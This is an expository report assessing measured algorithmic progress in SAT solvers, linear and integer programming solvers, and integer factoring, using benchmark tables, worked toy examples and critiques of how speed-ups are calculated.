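In 2019 Marques-Silva, who wrote the solver Grasp with Sakallah, said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. Sakallah said much the same in 2023. Biere, Fleury and colleagues tried to refute this in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023). They collected the winners of past competitions and some other historic solvers, and wrote nearly 10,000 lines of patches to get them working. They then ran the solvers on identical machines on the instances from seven competitions,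 with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance.

| Instances from | Posit 1995 | Grasp 1997 | Chaff 2001 | MiniSat 2006 | Winner of 2016 | Winner of 2022 | Winner of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (100) | 7 | 3 | 32 | 61 | 74 | 80 | 79 |
| 2011 (300) | 20 | 35 | 103 | 159 | 217 | 249 | 235 |
| 2019 (400) | 28 | 2 | 32 | 147 | 217 | 256 | 247 |
| 2020 (400) | 27 | 14 | 24 | 89 | 179 | 277 | 254 |
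| 2021 (400) | 35 | 18 | 51 | 138 | 228 | 290 | 274 |
| 2022 (400) | 24 | 7 | 47 | 147 | 237 | 281 | 272 |
| 2023 (400) | 30 | 15 | 87 | 125 | 181 | 232 | 285 |

These counts settle one part of the dispute by showing that SAT solvers improved after the mid-2000s. On every set, the 2022 winner solved between 1.3 and 3.1 times as many instances as MiniSat 2006.

How much SAT solvers have improved depends heavily on the test set. On the same hardware, the share of instances solved rose from MiniSat to the 2022 winner by 19 percentage points on the 2002 set and by 47 on the 2020 set. The 2002 set leaves little room for improvement, because MiniSat already solved 61 of its 100 instances. The newer sets tend to exaggerate improvement, because organisers look for instances that challenge current solvers, and solvers from 2006 will tend to do badly on those.

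The first two columns suggest that Grasp's best results among Marques-Silva's examples are a poor guide to its performance on other instances. Grasp beat Posit, a DPLL solver, by a factor of at least 50 on four of his nine instances, but Posit beat Grasp six times out of seven on the competition sets. This doesn't mean that clause learning was useless in the 1990s, because both programs do very badly on most of the competition instances, and Biere and colleagues started from a version of Grasp that Marques-Silva had patched in 2008.

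The 2023 results may show the same kind of selection among current solvers. That year's winner beat the 2022 winner by 53 instances on the 2023 set but trailed it on all six older sets. Entrants must submit their own instances, and 306 of the 400 instances in 2023 were new submissions, according to the SAT Competition. The winner shortened formulas by adding new variables, and several other strong entrants exploited symmetry. Biere and colleagues suspect that teams submitted instances that suited these techniques, and they ask whether the submission rule has introduced a large bias. The limit of 20 instances per participant does little to prevent such a bias if many teams favor the same kind of instance.

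Biere and colleagues admit that they have a stake in the outcome, since they enter or organise the competitions and "showing that solvers improved serves their agenda", and that developers train solvers on old competition instances. The 2023 set provides good evidence that the progress is real and not just a result of training on old instances, because most of its instances were new to every solver built before that year. The number of instances solved in this set rose from 125 for MiniSat 2006 to 181 for the 2016 winner and 232 for the 2022 winner.

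### Have the gains slowed?

SAT solvers probably improved faster from 2001 to 2006 than they have since, but there is no clear slowdown after 2006. On the 2022 instances, the number solved rose by 20 a year from Chaff in 2001 to MiniSat in 2006, by 9 a year over the next decade, and by about 7 a year from 2016 to 2022. On the 2020 instances, it rose by 13, 9 and 16 a year over the same periods. Gains were fastest from 2001 to 2006 on five of the seven sets. The pace after 2016 was higher than in the previous decade on three sets and lower on four, including the 2002 and 2011 sets, where few unsolved instances were still within solvers' reach.

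Biere and colleagues describe "quantum leaps every 3-5 years". The many advances since CDCL arrived have together improved solvers a lot, though Sakallah and Marques-Silva may be right that none of them matched CDCL itself.

More recent competitions can't extend the trend, because the instances and hardware changed too. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main-track winner solved 327 of 400 instances, ahead of rivals with 321 and 317. The 2026 winner solved 276, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a post by a research group in Karlsruhe that also competed. The drop doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The 2025 set included 100 instances from an earlier anniversary track, all with known answers, and the organisers had moved to a cluster with 30 gigabytes of memory instead of the 128 that developers were used to. They changed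 clusters again for 2026, and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gave only a range of 300 to 600 for the number of instances. Both winners build on Kissat, a solver that first won in 2020. This is consistent with steady refinement, but measuring the pace would require running the new winners on the old sets.

Even then, a flat count would be weak evidence that solvers had stopped getting faster. In 2026 the best solver in the 32-core track solved 300 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. In the 800-core track, the same solver had 200 seconds per instance, five times as much total processor time, and solved 301.

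## How fast has linear and integer programming improved?

The most quoted number in the debate comes from linear programming. Between 1988 and 2003, one production-planning model supposedly became 43 million times faster to solve. Machines contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The best-known measurements from those years are by Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell solvers. Later tests by other people give much smaller factors, partly because they use different models and partly because linear programming hardly improved for about a decade after 2004.

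### A linear program with two variables

Suppose a workshop makes toy trains and toy planes. A train earns $5 and takes 6 minutes of sawing and 1 minute of painting. A plane earns $4 and takes 4 minutes of sawing and 2 minutes of painting. The workshop has 24 minutes for sawing and 6 for painting. If it makes x trains and y planes, the linear program is:

maximise 5x + 4y

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

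On a graph, the possible plans fill a shape with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). At least one corner always has the highest profit. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, therefore moves from corner to corner as long as profit rises. Here it might go from (0, 0), with a profit of $0, to (4, 0), with $20, and then to (3, 1.5), with $21. The next corner, (0, 3), has a profit of only $12, so the method stops.

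Toy planes are sold whole, however, so x and y must be whole numbers. This makes the problem an integer program, and rounding doesn't solve it. Rounding up to three trains and two planes would require 26 minutes of sawing, which is too many. Rounding down to three trains and one plane would earn $19, but four trains and no planes would earn $20. A solver could check every whole-number plan in this example, but the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

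### How linear programming got faster

In the mid-1980s many people thought linear programming software was about as good as it would get. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, calls this belief "totally wrong".

One reason was a new family of algorithms. The simplex method can take exponential time on the hardest inputs. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan found an algorithm that never does, but it was slow in practice. Huang, Xiao and colleagues, who wrote *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (2026), know of no widely used solver that includes it. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm was both fast in theory and usable in practice. It led to today's barrier methods (also called interior-point methods), which move through the inside of the shape instead of along its edges. Each step involves solving a large system of equations, but NVIDIA,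 which makes a solver called cuOpt, says that 20 to 200 steps are usually enough, whatever the size of the problem.

Simplex algorithms improved at the same time. The original version, primal simplex, only considers plans that satisfy every constraint. Dual simplex starts with a plan that looks too profitable because it breaks some constraints, then adjusts it until it satisfies them all. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, gives timings for an airline model with 4,420 constraints, which CPLEX 1.0 had failed to solve in seven hours on a Cray supercomputer. With CPLEX 3.0 on a workstation, primal simplex took 27,765 seconds, dual simplex 2,440 and barrier 1,400. Dual simplex with a better rule for choosing the next step took 273 seconds, about a hundredth of the time primal simplex took on the same machine.

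Presolve, which simplifies a problem before the main algorithm starts, also helped. If the workshop had a rule against making more than ten trains, presolve could delete that rule, because sawing time already limits the workshop to four.

Solvers also became faster by handling zeros better. The largest linear program that Bixby's machine could hold in a 1999 study had 1,000,000 constraints and 1,685,236 variables. A full table of its coefficients would have about 1.7 trillion entries, but only one in 500,000 was nonzero, so code that skips the zeros avoids almost all of the arithmetic.

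### How integer programming got faster

Most solvers for integer programs use branch and bound. They begin by ignoring the whole-number rule, which in the toy example gives 1.5 planes and a profit of $21. No whole-number plan can earn more than that. The solver then splits the problem into two branches:

- With at most 1 plane, the best profit is $20.67, from 3⅓ trains and 1 plane.
- With at least 2 planes, the best profit is $18, from 2 trains and 2 planes.

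The solver splits the $20.67 branch again and finds that 4 trains and no planes earn $20. Whole-number plans earn whole dollars, so nothing else in that branch can beat $20. The $18 branch can't either, so the solver can stop.

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional plans without removing any whole-number ones. Adding an eighth of the sawing constraint to a quarter of the painting constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y must be whole numbers, their sum must be too, so x + y ≤ 4. With this constraint added, the best corner is (4, 0), so the solver doesn't need to branch.

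Solvers also use heuristics, quick methods that look for a good whole-number plan early. The better that plan is, the more branches the solver can drop.

Many of these ideas were decades old before commercial solvers used them. According to Bixby, the basic integer algorithms in commercial software changed little from the 1970s to the late 1990s, while theorists produced some thirty years of relevant results. In 1998 his team put as many of those results as possible into CPLEX 6.5, which was more than ten times faster than version 6.0. Huang and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one type of cutting plane at a time. Performance fell most without the oldest type, which Ralph Gomory had published in 1960. Solvers can therefore become much faster suddenly, long after the discoveries that made the speedup possible.

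### The 43,000-fold speed-up

The council got the famous example from Grötschel, but the timings behind it appear in Bixby's slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). The model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. CPLEX 1.0, from 1988, took 29.8 days to solve it on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, in a run that started in November 2002. On the same type of machine, CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, took 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, took 59.1 seconds. CPLEX 9.0 was thus about 43,500 times faster than CPLEX 1.0.

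This is a real measurement of algorithmic progress on one model, but the total speedup of 43 million was calculated rather than timed. If 1988 machines were a thousand times slower, one would have needed about 82 years to finish the CPLEX 1.0 run.

The model also had 400,000 constraints, far more than a solver from 1988 could be expected to handle well. A 1986 comparison of solvers for personal computers used problems with up to about 1,000 constraints, and the airline model that CPLEX 1.0 couldn't solve had 4,420. Newer solvers tend to improve most on large problems. When Bixby compared CPLEX versions from 1997 to 2001 on 677 linear programs, the average speed-up was 2.3, but on models with more than 500,000 constraints it was over 20.

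### Bixby's broader tests

In his 2002 review, Bixby reported results for many linear programs and concluded that machines and algorithms had each made solving them about 1,000 times faster. A model that would once have taken a year to solve now took less than 30 seconds. In a 2004 update, he reported speedups since 1988 of 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from machines.

The production-planning model therefore improved about 13 times as much as the average in Bixby's tests over nearly the same years. It is a poor guide to the typical linear program, though the average speedup of 3,300 times is still a lot of progress.

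Even 3,300 is generous in one respect. For each model, Bixby compared old primal simplex with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier, but a user doesn't know in advance which will be fastest. Bixby acknowledged that people might question this method. However, a user with several processor cores can run all three at once and take the first answer.

Progress then nearly stopped. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard algorithms for linear programming had seen "essentially no improvements" since 2004, and in 2017 he still reported "little progress since 2004". By 2022 he had revised this slightly, saying that there was no significant improvement until about 2015 but that simplex algorithms then became about three times faster on large models. Vendors have little reason to understate progress, so these remarks are more persuasive than their claims of large gains. When the council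 published its example in 2010, linear programming algorithms had hardly improved for six years.

Integer programming kept improving during those years, and Bixby's figures for it are even larger. In late 2007 he ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 on, on 1,892 real-world models with a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. He compared each version with the next, using the models that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the average speed-ups together. The product was over 29,000. Koch and colleagues cite Lodi, who compared the first and last of these versions directly and found an average speed-up of only 67.9. Lodi used the same time limit and almost the same number of models, so the two figures probably come from much the same runs.

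How can they differ so much? An invented example with two models, three versions and a limit of 10,000 seconds shows one way:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Model B | unsolved | unsolved | 100 s |

From version 1 to version 2, only model A counts, and the speed-up is 100. From version 2 to version 3, the speed-up is 1 for model A and 100 for model B, if B's unsolved run counts as 10,000 seconds. The geometric mean of those two is 10, so multiplying the speed-ups for the two steps gives 100 × 10 = 1,000. But comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 100 for each model. Multiplying gives a higher figure because model B is left out of the average until it improves.

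The direct comparison instead understates progress. Version 1 might have needed a year for model B, but it is counted as finishing in 10,000 seconds. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15 percent of the models in Lodi's test within the limit, so 67.9 is almost certainly too low. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point about Bixby's tests and considers the overall estimate conservative, even though the person who ran them led Gurobi and had an incentive to show large progress. Time limits make old solvers look better, but the multiplication can overstate progress by more than the limits understate it.

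### Old and new solvers on one machine

The factors of 9 and 50 that Koch and colleagues found cover about 2001 to 2020, including the years when linear programming solvers did not get faster. Their study depends less on a single vendor than Bixby's does. Most of the team worked at research institutes in Berlin, although one listed affiliation is the German branch of FICO, which makes the solver Xpress. IBM, FICO and MOSEK supplied the old solver versions.

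The old group consisted of versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK. The new group had later versions of all three, plus Gurobi and COPT. The comparison used only the fastest solver from each group on each instance, and MOSEK and COPT were not in the mixed-integer tests. Both groups could solve 56 of the 60 linear programs within 24 hours, but only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs, and the averages cover only these instances.

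Speed-ups on individual problems vary widely around the averages. In a table of nine mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues compare old solvers on a Pentium III with new ones on an Intel i7. The time to solve nw04 fell from 54 seconds to 1.62, a speed-up of 33. Since hardware gave a factor of about 20, algorithms contributed less than a factor of two. At the other extreme, the time for neos1171737 fell from 116,745 seconds to 2.67, a speed-up of nearly 44,000. The old solver examined 28,354 branches, while the new one solved the problem without branching.

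The factor of 50 leaves out the largest improvements. MIPLIB 2017, a public library of integer programs, has 240 benchmark instances, including 149 that no old solver could solve within a day on the modern machine. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average for these. A day is 830 times as long, so the average speed-up on these instances must be more than 830, but nobody knows how much more.

If unfinished runs are included, the average speed-up depends heavily on the time limit and the penalty applied to them. Counting each unfinished run as the full limit gives an average speed-up on MIPLIB 2017 of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Some benchmarks multiply the time for unfinished runs by ten or a hundred as a penalty, which raises the 24-hour figure to 1,647 or 8,125 respectively. Koch and colleagues therefore report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable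 instances separately.

But the choice of instances probably makes progress look faster than it was for typical users. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set includes only instances that at least one current solver could solve within four hours and that took at least half of the solvers ten seconds or more. These rules exclude problems that solvers still can't solve and many that have long been easy, leaving many that recently became solvable. Developers also tuned their solvers on MIPLIB instances. The average also leaves out five problems from the 2003 edition that were still unsolved in 2022.

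The pool of linear programming solvers also grew from three to five, which gives more chances of a fast result. On MIPLIB 2017, Koch and colleagues found that the best solver for each instance finished more instances in 2 seconds than the worst solver for each instance did in 4 hours. Anyone with only one solver may have seen less progress than the study suggests.

### Independent benchmarks

Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published comparisons of solvers since around the late 1990s. His benchmarks are the main independent check on vendors' claims. Mittelmann recounts in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) that Gurobi used his results at a 2018 conference to claim that its solver was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress. The claim was based on 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances. Gurobi apologised on the last day of the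 conference, but IBM and FICO demanded that Mittelmann remove their solvers from his benchmarks. His *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* reports that Gurobi withdrew in August 2024 and Alibaba's MindOpt in December. His tables now omit several leading commercial solvers, so they can't show how fast the best software is improving.

Small differences in benchmark times are noisy. In 2025 Mittelmann shuffled the rows and columns of the MIPLIB instances, which doesn't change the mathematics. The solver COPT averaged 133 seconds and Huawei's OptVerse averaged 117. After he shuffled the instances differently and ran the test again, COPT averaged 101 seconds and OptVerse 173. Changes to the solvers may explain part of this, but a gain of 20 or 30 percent from one year to the next could easily be luck.

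Mittelmann also gives the largest figure. In slides he updated in March 2026, he put the historic speed-up for mixed-integer programming at 10^12, or one trillion. In 2017 Bixby put the algorithmic gain since 1991 at over 1.3 million, and estimated that a 2017 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2017 machine. Together, Bixby's figures imply that machines became about 1.3 million / 300 = 4,300 times faster, for a combined gain of about 5.6 billion. Mittelmann's figure is nearly 180 times larger. Progress before 1991 or after 2017 might explain the difference, but Mittelmann gives no derivation, so his figure is weak evidence even though he is an independent source.

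### Linear programming on graphics processors

In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Simplex and barrier methods depend on sparse equations that are poorly suited to GPUs.

Since then, researchers have turned to the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. In the toy example, it would keep tentative prices for a minute of sawing and a minute of painting, along with a tentative plan. It would raise the price of sawing if the plan used too much sawing time, and add trains to the plan if a train earned more than its minutes cost. Many small adjustments like these bring the plan and the prices close to the best answer. Each adjustment takes little more than multiplying by the table of coefficients, work that a GPU can split among thousands of cores.

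PDLP is an improved version of this method, and some of the improvements have nothing to do with hardware. In an example from a 2026 workshop of JuMP, a project for optimisation software, the basic method took 17,680 steps. Rescaling the problem cut this to 1,680, and restarting the method at intervals cut it to 440. Lu and Yang (2023), in *cuPDLP.jl*, wrote a GPU version and found its performance comparable to Gurobi's on standard benchmarks. *cuPDLPx* (2025), which presents a later version, credits this line of work with influencing Gurobi, COPT, Xpress and cuOpt. Gurobi argued in 2023 that GPUs were a poor fit for such problems, but its *What Can a GPU-Accelerated Solver Do for You?* now advertises them for very large linear programs.

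Mittelmann's 2025 results on 65 linear programs include these averages:

| Solver | Hardware | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Desktop processor | 25.3 s | 65 |
| PDLP | Desktop processor | 421 s | 50 |
| cuPDLP | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 47.1 s | 56 |
| cuOpt | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 22.4 s | 62 |
| COPT (GPU version) | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 21.2 s | 64 |

Here the gain appears only when the algorithm and the hardware change together, so it no longer makes sense to divide the credit between them. On the desktop processor, PDLP is about 17 times slower than COPT, so a test with the hardware held constant would show no algorithmic progress. An old simplex solver gains nothing from a GPU, so running the same solver on both chips would show no hardware progress. Integer programming has a similar case. GAMS, which sells optimisation software, reports in *Expanding the focus introducing the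 mipfeas benchmark* (2026) that cuOpt's score fell from 0.0651 on an H100 to 0.0383 on the newer B200 (lower is better), and attributes this to both better software and the new chip.

The comparison between processors isn't quite fair, either. Mittelmann's *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* gives a time limit of 15,000 seconds for ordinary processors and 1,000 for GPUs. If unfinished runs count as the full limit, a failure adds less to a solver's average time on a GPU. With the longer limit, the nine instances that cuPDLP didn't finish could raise its average from 47 seconds to as much as 73.

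GPU solvers of this kind also tend to give less precise answers. Huang and colleagues put their typical error tolerance at around one part in 10,000, while simplex finds an exact corner, apart from rounding errors. Extra precision can take much longer. In a test by Mittelmann on related problems with quadratic objectives, cuOpt took about eight times longer on average with a tolerance of 10^-8 than with 10^-4.

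## How fast has integer factoring improved?

Measured progress in SAT and linear programming depends heavily on who chose the instances and when. This is less of a problem for factoring, because the RSA challenge, which ran from 1991 to 2007, published its numbers in advance, when nobody could factor most of them. But record-setters can use as much computing time as they like, so the records alone don't show how much the algorithms improved.

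### Two squares

The simplest method is trial division, which divides N by 2, 3, 5 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. For N = 2041 it succeeds at 13, the sixth prime, because 2041 = 13 × 157. The hardest numbers to factor are products of two primes of similar size. If such a number has 100 digits, trial division may have to try nearly every prime below 10^50.

Faster methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, traces this idea to Maurice Kraitchik in the 1920s and uses it to factor 2041. The square root of 2041 is about 45.2, so the search starts with values of x near 45:

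| x | x² - 2041 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | -192 | -1 × 2^6 × 3 |
| 44 | -105 | -1 × 3 × 5 × 7 |
| 45 | -16 | -1 × 2^4 |
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5^2 |

None of these numbers is a square, but -192 × -16 × 75 = 230,400, which is 480². The minus signs cancel and every prime appears an even number of times. The matching values of x multiply to 43 × 45 × 46 = 89,010, which leaves a remainder of 1,247 when divided by 2041. Each x² differs from x² - 2041 by exactly 2041, so 1247² and 480² must differ by a multiple of 2041:

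1247² - 480² = (1247 - 480) × (1247 + 480) = 767 × 1727 = 649 × 2041

Here 13 divides 767 and 157 divides 1727, so the greatest common divisor of 767 and 2041 is 13. A computer can find this divisor very quickly.

Some pairs of squares don't separate the two primes. Starting from x = 41, 45 and 49 leads to 601 and 1440, which add up to 2041, so both primes divide the sum. At least half of the possible pairs work, so a program that gets one that doesn't can try another.

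### From continued fractions to the quadratic sieve

Numbers like -192 and 75 are useful because they are smooth, meaning that all their prime factors are small. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison found a systematic way to combine them. The program records which primes appear an odd number of times in each smooth number's factorization, then uses linear algebra to find a set of smooth numbers whose product contains every prime an even number of times. If the list of allowed primes has B entries (counting -1 as one), any B + 1 smooth numbers contain such a set. A longer list makes smooth numbers more common, but the program then needs more of them.

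Brillhart and Morrison took their candidates from the continued fraction of √N, a series of fractions that approach √N. These candidates are below 2√N, and smaller numbers are more likely to be smooth. According to Pomerance, hard 20-digit numbers could barely be factored in 1970, but by 1980 this method was making 50-digit factorisations commonplace.

The program still had to test each candidate by trial division, and nearly all of them failed. In 1981 Pomerance saw that a sieve could do this much faster, an idea that became the quadratic sieve. In the example above, 5 divides x² - 2041 at x = 46, so it also divides it at 51, 56 and every fifth value after that. A program can step along the list and divide each small prime out of only the candidates it divides, without testing the others.

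At first Pomerance had trouble getting anyone to try it. The values of x² - N grow as x moves away from √N, and many people thought this was too great a handicap. Jim Davis, who was programming the method for a Cray supercomputer at Sandia Laboratories, found a way to switch to a new quadratic polynomial when the values became too large. The switch barely changed the theoretical running time but made the method much more practical. By 1990 the record was 116 digits. In 1994 a project that gathered computer time over the internet took eight months to factor RSA-129, a 129-digit number that a *Scientific American* column had once estimated to be safe for 40 quadrillion years.

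### The number field sieve

In 1988 John Pollard proposed another method, for numbers of a special form. By 1990 Joe Buhler, Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance had worked out how to apply it to any number. This number field sieve starts by writing N in powers of some smaller number m. With m = 12,

2041 = 12³ + 2 × 12² + 2 × 12 + 1

so the polynomial x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1 equals 2041 at x = 12. By luck, this polynomial is the product of x + 1 and x² + x + 1, which equal 13 and 157 at x = 12, so the search is already over. With a large N this almost never happens. The program then works in two number systems at once, the ordinary whole numbers and a larger system that includes a root of the polynomial. It looks for pairs of numbers that are smooth in both systems, and combines them into two squares as before.

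The number field sieve's advantage comes from its smaller candidates. Candidates in the quadratic sieve have more than half as many digits as N, while the length of those in the number field sieve grows only as about the two-thirds power of N's length. This makes smooth candidates much easier to find when N is large.

### Running times in L-notation

Researchers describe the running times of these methods with the formula

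L_N[a, c] = exp(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1 - a))

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, about 2.3 times the number of digits in N. If a were 1, the running time would be N^c, which is exponential in the number of digits, and if a were 0, it would be a power of ln N, which is polynomial. The quadratic sieve is halfway, with a = 1/2 and c = 1. The number field sieve has a = 1/3 and c = 1.923.

For a 100-digit number, ln N is about 230 and ln ln N about 5.44. The quadratic sieve then needs about exp(√(230 × 5.44)) = exp(35.4) steps, or 2 × 10^15. The same calculation for each method gives:

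| Method | Formula | Steps at 100 digits | Steps at 250 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | √N | 10^50 | 10^125 |
| Continued fractions | L_N[1/2, 1.414] | 5 × 10^21 | 10^37 |
| Quadratic sieve | L_N[1/2, 1] | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Number field sieve | L_N[1/3, 1.923] | 7 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^23 |

The number field sieve needs about three times as many steps as the quadratic sieve at 100 digits, but about 270 times fewer at 250 digits. The formulas give equal step counts at about 124 digits. This fits Pomerance's 1996 account, in which everyone agreed that the quadratic sieve was better below 100 digits and the number field sieve above 130, but opinions differed about the sizes in between.

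That agreement is partly luck, because the formulas omit constant factors and a correction in the exponent that shrinks slowly as N grows. They also rest on plausible assumptions that nobody has proved. For a 130-digit number, they predict that the number field sieve needs 77 percent as many steps as the quadratic sieve. But when a team used the number field sieve to factor RSA-130 in 1996, it took an estimated 15 percent or so of the computer time that the quadratic sieve would have needed.

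### How much of the record growth came from algorithms?

Grace reports that the factoring record grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. The 222 is probably a mistake, since *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at the French computing laboratory LORIA, gives 232 digits for RSA-768, which was factored in December 2009. Using 232 hardly changes the yearly figure.

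The computing time per record also rose, by a factor of about 10,000 after 1990, so Grace couldn't say how much of the growth in record size came from better algorithms. She didn't know how many digits people could factor in a fixed amount of time. She also found no reasonable way to estimate how fast computing times should have grown without better algorithms, which she could have compared with the actual times. The units also changed around 2000, from years on a machine that executes a million instructions per second to years on a 1 GHz processor, and she had to guess the conversion.

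The quadratic sieve's formula gives a crude version of the missing estimate. By that formula, going from 116 digits, the record in 1990, to the 232 digits of 2009 should have taken about 200 million times as many steps. Computing time rose only 10,000-fold, so factoring a 232-digit number took about 1/20,000 of the computing time the formula predicts, an improvement of 68 percent a year over 19 years. Faster processors shouldn't explain this, because Grace's units already roughly adjust for processor speed.

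The switch to the number field sieve accounts for a factor of about 120. The remaining factor of about 170 combines better parameters and code with any errors in the formula or the unit conversion, which could be large. If the true exponents were 10 percent smaller than those in the formula, the total gain would be about 3,000 instead of 20,000. Even that smaller gain would be 53 percent a year, compared with 41 percent for hardware that doubles in speed every two years. But this gain is for 232-digit numbers. At 116 digits, the formulas show no benefit from the number field sieve.

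### Records since 2009

All the records since RSA-768 have used the number field sieve. The challenge numbers' names are confusing because some give the length in digits and others in bits.

| Number | Digits | Factored | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | 953 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | About 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | About 13 GPU-years |
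| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year. The record has grown by 38 digits since 2009, or about 2.3 digits a year, which is less than half of Grace's rate. By the formula, RSA-896 needed about 40 times as many steps as RSA-768. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would have become more than 300 times faster over the same period, so reaching these records didn't require better algorithms.

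Factoring records also depend on how much effort people put into setting them, so a long gap between records doesn't mean that the algorithms didn't improve. Nobody beat the RSA-768 record for ten years, and then one team factored both RSA-240 and RSA-250 within three months.

Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, describe both of those computations. They thought a comparison with RSA-768 after ten years would have "very limited meaning", so they measured their progress on the discrete logarithm problem instead. That problem asks for the exponent x such that g^x leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime p. A variant of the number field sieve also solves this problem.

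In the previous discrete logarithm record, set in 2016 for a 768-bit prime, the search for smooth numbers took about 4,000 core-years. Boudot and colleagues ran their code on processors identical to those used in 2016 and estimated that it would have needed about 3,100 core-years for a 795-bit prime, which should be about 2.25 times harder. On the same hardware, the search had therefore become about 2.9 times more efficient (2.25 × 4,000 / 3,100). Over three and a half years, that is an improvement of 36 percent a year, not far below the usual rate for hardware.

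The gain came from carefully chosen parameters, which the team tested in advance by simulating the computation, and from ideas that specialists already knew. One of these ideas was more than a decade old, but as far as the team knew, nobody had used it in a practical computation. The team used it only for the discrete logarithm, so factoring probably gained less. A single comparison with another team's computation is also weak evidence for a yearly rate.

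The 2026 records came from moving existing software to graphics processors. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260 with an optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program that Boudot's team had used. AI coding agents helped him write and tune the code. Lu estimates the cost at $414,000 and says he made the sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods. As with linear programming on GPUs, both the program and the hardware changed, so the factor of ten doesn't measure algorithmic progress.

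Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to help move CADO-NFS to GPUs for RSA-896. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, Weis stressed that this did not significantly speed up the algorithm itself.

### A few large steps, with a lot of refinement

In theory, factoring improved in a few large steps, the last by 1990. Don Coppersmith later found a version of the number field sieve that lowers c, the constant in the exponent of the running time, from 1.923 to 1.902. In theory, this removes about 45 percent of the steps at 250 digits, but by 1996 specialists had long regarded it as completely impractical.

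The large algorithmic steps sped up factoring a lot. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* is a version of the quadratic sieve that runs entirely on GPUs. In July 2026 it factored RSA-155, apparently the largest number ever factored with that method. The newer number field sieve had already factored RSA-155 by 2000. The Paderborn project was probably not an all-out effort, but it suggests that some 25 years of better hardware did little more than make up for using the older method.

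Still, the 1998 mailing-list post exaggerated when it credited algorithms with almost all of the previous 25 years' progress. According to the formulas, the number field sieve needs 35 million times fewer steps than continued fractions at 130 digits, about the record size at the time. That is a gain of about 25 doublings. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would have contributed 12.5 doublings, so algorithms account for about two thirds of the total doublings.

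The refinement between and after these steps wasn't particularly slow either. Better parameters and code may have contributed as much from 1990 to 2009 as the change of method did, and the discrete logarithm test shows that substantial gains remained decades later. The large steps also needed refinement before they were useful in practice. The number field sieve worked for general numbers in theory by 1990, but it didn't take the record until 1996. Factoring is a good example of fast progress up to 2009. The evidence since then is much weaker, because nobody has published a comparison of old and new factoring programs on the same machine that covers the whole period.

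Another large step may be coming, but so far the only evidence is a rumour. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck out the comment and that neither company has announced such a result. The article also mentions factoring results that Google Research published on 25 November. These concern subexponential algorithms, the class that includes both sieves, and do not break RSA. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm could factor a 2,048-bit number in about three days on a quantum computer with some 23,000 qubits of a particular kind, according to an estimate in UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, but nobody has built such a machine.

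## What does the survey of 113 algorithm families show?

Sherry and Thompson listed 113 algorithm families and then looked up how much each had improved. They found enormous progress in some families and almost none in others. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was more than twice as high for very large problems as for small ones.

### Which families they counted

Sherry and Thompson used course syllabi from 20 top-ranked computer science programmes to pick 11 subfields that many of the programmes taught, including combinatorics, cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield, they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. This gave them 57 books, because some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades. They included a problem if one of the books treated it as important and at least one research paper had addressed it. The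 second condition was meant to exclude classroom puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

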